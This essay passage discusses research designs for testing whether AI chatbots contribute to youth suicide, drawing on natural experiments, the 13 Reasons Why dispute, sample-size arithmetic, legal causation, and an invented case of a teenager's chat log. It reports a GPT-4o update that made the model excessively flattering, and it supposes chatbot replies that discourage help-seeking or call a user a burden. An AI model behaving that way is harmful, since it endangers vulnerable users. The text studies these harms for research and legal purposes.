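Users' distress after losing a chatbot does not settle whether it had been good for them. They might be distressed because they lost a real source of support, or because they had become dependent on something that was harming them. People who give up cigarettes also feel worse at first, and 14 days is too short to see what happens next. The researchers used software to analyze the language of posts, and it may have counted some posts mourning a "dead" companion as signs of suicidal thinking.

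Character.AI's age ban could provide better evidence. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then completed the ban on 25 November. Users aged 18 and 19 kept their access. If suicide attempts then fell more among 16- and 17-year-olds than among 18- and 19-year-olds, the ban would be one plausible reason.

But children can easily enter a false age, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out, and some may have moved to a different chatbot. Suppose that 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds used Character.AI, that half of them stopped, and that stopping cut their risk by 20 percent. If users had been at average risk, the rate for the whole age group would fall by only 1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Researchers would need to know which users actually lost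 access.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Because users kept access to ChatGPT throughout, researchers could study the effect of sycophancy separately from the distress of losing a companion. They could compare emergency visits on the affected days with visits just before and after. A few days would be long enough to detect an immediate effect, but not the slow dependence that families describe.

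Companies also release features at different times in different places, and Chai, a companion app, blocked free use in certain countries. Regions that don't yet have a feature can be compared with those that do. If suicide attempts rose in one region after another, each time soon after the feature arrived, a national news story or an exam season would be a poor explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the company chose the order of release at random.

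Without such an event, researchers have to compare companion users with similar people who do not use companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) took this approach with Reddit users and, as Do and colleagues summarise it, found increases in several kinds of distressed language among companion users. In interviews, users also described feeling validated and being able to rehearse social situations. Matching people on their posts can't account for troubles they never posted about.

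### The same person in different weeks

Another design compares each person's periods of heavy use with their periods of light use. Family history, personality and childhood experiences stay the same from one week to the next, so they can't explain any difference between the two.

Zuromski and colleagues propose doing this with teenagers at high risk, such as patients from a psychiatric ward. Several times a day, each would answer a short survey about their mood, suicidal thoughts and where they had turned for support, including to a chatbot. The teenagers could also share their chat logs or use a version of a chatbot that the researchers run. The researchers could then compare two evenings when the same teenager felt equally bad but talked to a chatbot on one and a friend on the other.

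The order of events would help show whether a chatbot contributed to suicidal thoughts. If these thoughts increase in the hours after long conversations, by more than the person's earlier mood would predict, the chatbot is a more likely cause. If low mood nearly always comes first, heavy use looks more like a symptom. However, a break-up could lead someone both to talk to a chatbot that evening and to have suicidal thoughts a few hours later, without the chatbot making any difference.

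Morrin and colleagues also suggest recording how sure people feel after a conversation, how strongly they want to continue it, and how they sleep that night. They would like supervised experiments that compare different levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a risky conversation. Many chatbots stop abruptly when suicide comes up, and nobody has established that this is harmless. Researchers would have to step in if they saw a dangerous message, so such experiments would probably underestimate how often conversations end badly.

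### The warning from *13 Reasons Why*

The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, about a girl who dies by suicide and leaves tapes explaining why, was released on 31 March 2017. It seemed to offer an unusually clean natural experiment because it became available to the entire country on a known date, but researchers still disagree about its effect.

A team led by Jeffrey Bridge, funded partly by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), used monthly death records from 2013 onwards to forecast how many suicides to expect. According to NIMH's *Release of “13 Reasons Why” Associated with Increase in Youth Suicide Rates*, the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 17 was 28.9 percent higher in April than it would otherwise have been. The team estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. They found no significant change in suicides among adults, or in homicides, which they had included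 because the series should not affect them.

Two details did not fit. The increase was mainly among boys, though the team had expected girls to be particularly affected. And the rate was already higher than forecast in March, before the series came out.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend from the same data and found that the rise among boys in April was no larger than the rise in March. Suicide among young men aged 15 to 19 rose 20 percent between 2016 and 2017, an increase that one television series was unlikely to explain. Among girls, Romer found a small increase only in April, but it was not statistically significant.

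Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They added that their models did allow for trends and seasons, and that Romer's analysis had reproduced the April increase. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that their forecast assumed a straight-line trend when the rate was curving upward. Discussion of the series on Twitter had surged only in April, and Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April.

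Romer has the better argument about timing, because trailers would have to be about as harmful as the series to explain the increase in March. But the reanalysis doesn't show that the series was harmless, since the upward trend could mask a real effect.

In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) pooled an American and a Canadian study of the series, treating the month of promotion separately. They estimated that suicides among young people were 18 percent higher after the release (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 27 percent). Members of the team had led both studies, and the team found signs of publication bias in the wider research. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review of 27 studies, reported both harms and benefits, as well as weaknesses in the studies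 that limited any causal conclusion.

If the 18 percent estimate is right, a story can contribute to suicides even though it can't reply to anyone. Critics who say earlier fears about media came to nothing would have to make an exception for it. Families would also find it harder to show that chatbots play a distinctive causal role, because an effect of the same size would not distinguish a chatbot from a story.

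The dispute also suggests how to study chatbots. Before looking at the data, researchers should state whom they expect the product to harm and how soon. They should use daily or weekly figures to tell whether a rise began before the supposed cause. National totals are even less suitable for chatbots, which spread gradually and give every user different replies.

### How many people a study would need

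Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 12, a rate ratio of 1.2. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, called 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, the number of person-years needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

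where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. A person-year is one person followed for one year. With rates of 0.00010 and 0.00012, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million

Researchers would therefore have to follow 4.3 million users and 4.3 million similar non-users for a year, and would expect about 516 deaths among the users and 430 among the non-users. For comparison, the four-week part of the Oxford trial of warmer and colder chatbots amounted to about 156 person-years. Detecting a doubled risk would take only about 235,000 person-years per group, but detecting a 10 percent increase would take more than 16 million.

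Suicide attempts are a more practical outcome because they are much more common. If 1,000 of every 100,000 people attempted suicide in a year, a rate ratio of 1.2 would be detectable with about 43,000 person-years per group. In a high-risk group where the figure was 10,000 per 100,000, about 4,300 would be enough. (Both rates are illustrative.)

Counting attempts is still a substitute for counting deaths. Boys account for most suicide deaths in the age group that Bridge's team studied, so a chatbot that affected girls and boys differently could change attempts and deaths by different amounts. Hospital visits and crisis-line calls are also common enough to study, but they are harder to interpret because a chatbot that persuaded more people to seek help would increase both. Researchers would need to separate people who sought help after an attempt from people who sought it before one.

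A large chatbot company could supply enough users. Two groups of 4.3 million are about 1 percent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. Companies also control which version each user receives, so they could assign versions at random. They could do the same in the early tests of safer designs that Orben and Matias propose.

Outside researchers would need to know which version each person used and when, how the company chose who got it, and how long they spent on each kind of conversation. They would also need the messages that the software flagged for self-harm, the chatbot's replies, and records of whether users followed up on a referral. An independent body could link these records to hospital and death records, keeping names separate from the rest of the data, as Morrin and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the study would depend on people volunteering their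 chat logs, which those who have died cannot do.

Companies have little reason to hand over such data. The University of Cambridge quotes Matias as saying that some technology executives have allegedly refused both to put substantial resources into safety research without causal evidence and to fund the work that would produce that evidence. If a company withholds the records that could show harm, we can infer little about its product from the lack of proof.

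### From a doubled risk to one person's death

Even a perfect study of millions would leave specific causation open. As in the calculation about K.G.M.'s claim, the share of cases among exposed people that would not otherwise have occurred is

(RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the rate ratio. The share passes one half only if the risk more than doubles, which is why courts often look for a doubled risk. In 1995 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

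The rule can be unfair to either side. If a product had a rate ratio of 1.8, it would have caused 44 percent of the deaths among its users, but every family relying on the statistic alone would lose its case. With a rate ratio of 2.2, all of these families would win, including the 45 percent whose relative would have died anyway.

The formula also assumes that the product prevents no deaths, so it can understate the deaths caused by a product that comforts some people and harms others. Suppose that 100 users would have died without a chatbot. If the chatbot saves 40 of them but causes 60 other deaths, the total is 120. The rate ratio is 1.2, and the formula attributes one death in six to the chatbot, although the chatbot caused half of them.

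Timing creates a similar problem. If, over ten years, a chatbot causes 20 extra deaths and brings forward 30 of the 100 that would have happened anyway, it has affected 50 of the 120 deaths, or 42 percent, but the formula still gives 17 percent.

Finally, a rate ratio is an average, which a court can combine with evidence about the person who died. A rate ratio of 1.2 means 20 extra deaths for every 100 expected anyway, so the starting odds that the chatbot made the difference are one to five. If the messages in a chat log are more than five times as likely to appear when a chatbot causes a death as when it does not, causation becomes more likely than not. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, because no one can separate the past deaths that chatbots caused from those they did not, but the calculation shows how strong the evidence from a log must be when the general effect is small.

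### What to look for in a chat log

In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects chatbot companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this with the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis. A time-stamped log can help if investigators read it alongside other records.

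Investigators should start with the period before the person used the chatbot. Diaries, searches, medical notes and messages to friends may show whether the person already had a plan for suicide. If so, the chatbot didn't give them the idea, but it could still have turned an old plan into an immediate one. Earlier thoughts of suicide without a plan are weaker evidence for the chatbot company's defense.

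It also matters who brought up suicide. If the user always did, the log may mostly record distress that came from elsewhere. The case for a causal role would be stronger if the chatbot returned to suicide after the user had changed the subject, especially if it used a stored memory to do so.

The most direct test is whether particular replies came before changes in intent. Independent readers could rate how determined the user sounded in each message and look for a shift after certain kinds of reply. Morrin and colleagues point out that therapy researchers already code transcripts this way and link small moments in a session to later results. One shift could be a coincidence, but that would be less likely if the user repeatedly wavered, received encouragement and then became more determined.

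When a chatbot has displaced other help, there is usually evidence outside the chat log, such as a missed appointment or unanswered messages from a friend. Investigators should also check whether the person had been seeking help before using the chatbot, because it can't displace help that no one would have sought.

Investigators should also examine breaks in use. If someone improved whenever their phone was broken or they were on holiday without a signal, and got worse on returning to the chatbot, that would support the family's claim. A break that happened by chance is better evidence than one a parent imposed after an argument. Getting worse during a break is ambiguous, since Do and colleagues found signs of distress when people lost an AI companion.

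### One invented case, read both ways

Leah, an invented 17-year-old, starts using a companion chatbot in January. In March she writes to it that she does not want to be alive. On a Tuesday in May, she asks it whether she has to tell her school counsellor about this at Thursday's appointment, and it replies, "You don't have to tell her everything." She misses the appointment. In June she spends a week at a lake without a phone signal, and her aunt finds her cheerful. The day she gets home, she talks to the chatbot for four hours. She attempts suicide the next night and survives.

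Her parents' lawyer can make a strong case from this. Nobody knew of a plan before January, the chatbot's reply came before the missed appointment, and Leah improved while she was not using the chatbot and relapsed when she returned to it.

The company's lawyer then produces more records. Leah had written down a plan in a notebook the previous October, and she was always the one who mentioned suicide. The chatbot's reply in May continued, "but please tell her that you don't feel safe." Leah had emailed the counsellor that afternoon to cancel, three hours before the conversation. Her boyfriend left her on the day she came home from the lake.

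The email refutes the claim that the reply made her cancel, and the full quotation makes the reply look much better. The notebook proves that the chatbot did not give her the idea, but it doesn't explain why she acted in June rather than October. The break-up and the four hours of conversation are both plausible reasons, and the case now depends on what was said in that conversation. If Leah wrote that she was going to ring her aunt and the chatbot told her that she would only be a burden, the chatbot may well have made a difference despite everything else. A search engine would not have answered her that way, though a cruel friend might have. If the chatbot spent the four hours urging her to ring, her parents' case is weak.

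Both lawyers benefited from choosing what to quote, so a court would need the entire log, with timestamps. Hindsight is harder to correct. People who know that Leah attempted suicide will see warnings in messages that would otherwise look ordinary, and Leah's own memory of what influenced her may change too. One remedy is to mix her log with those of similar users who came to no harm, end every log at a comparable point, and ask readers who don't know the outcomes to pick out the dangerous replies. If the replies in her log did not stand out, they would be weaker evidence, although a common reply could still hurt someone unusually vulnerable.

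### Findings that would favour each view

The "moral panic" column below describes harm that is absent or very small. An ordinary contribution is one that a song, a game, a search engine or another person would also have made.

| Evidence | Would favour moral panic | Would favour an ordinary contribution | Would favour a distinctive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a chatbot or an alternative | Attempts no higher with the chatbot, in a study large enough to detect a small effect in vulnerable users | Attempts higher than with a neutral activity, but similar to those with fixed stories or search results on the same subject | Attempts higher than with any of the alternatives |
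| A safer version tested against the usual one | No difference in attempts | Fewer attempts, but only because the safer version withholds information that users could also find by searching | Fewer attempts when the company changes only flattery, memory or the way the chatbot replies |
| Age bans and withdrawals | No lasting fall in attempts among people who really stopped | A lasting fall, similar to the fall after limits on other media | A lasting fall, larger than after limits on other media |
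| The same person in different weeks | Low mood comes before heavy use, and use does not predict later suicidal thoughts | Suicidal thoughts increase after use, as they do after equal time with other media on the same subject | Suicidal thoughts increase more after chatbot use than after other media or talking to a friend, at the same starting mood |
| Chat logs compared with those of unharmed users | Harmful replies are equally common in both | Replies mainly repeat what the person had already found elsewhere | Replies that discourage help or answer hesitation with encouragement come before changes in intent, and are much more common in the logs of people who came to harm |
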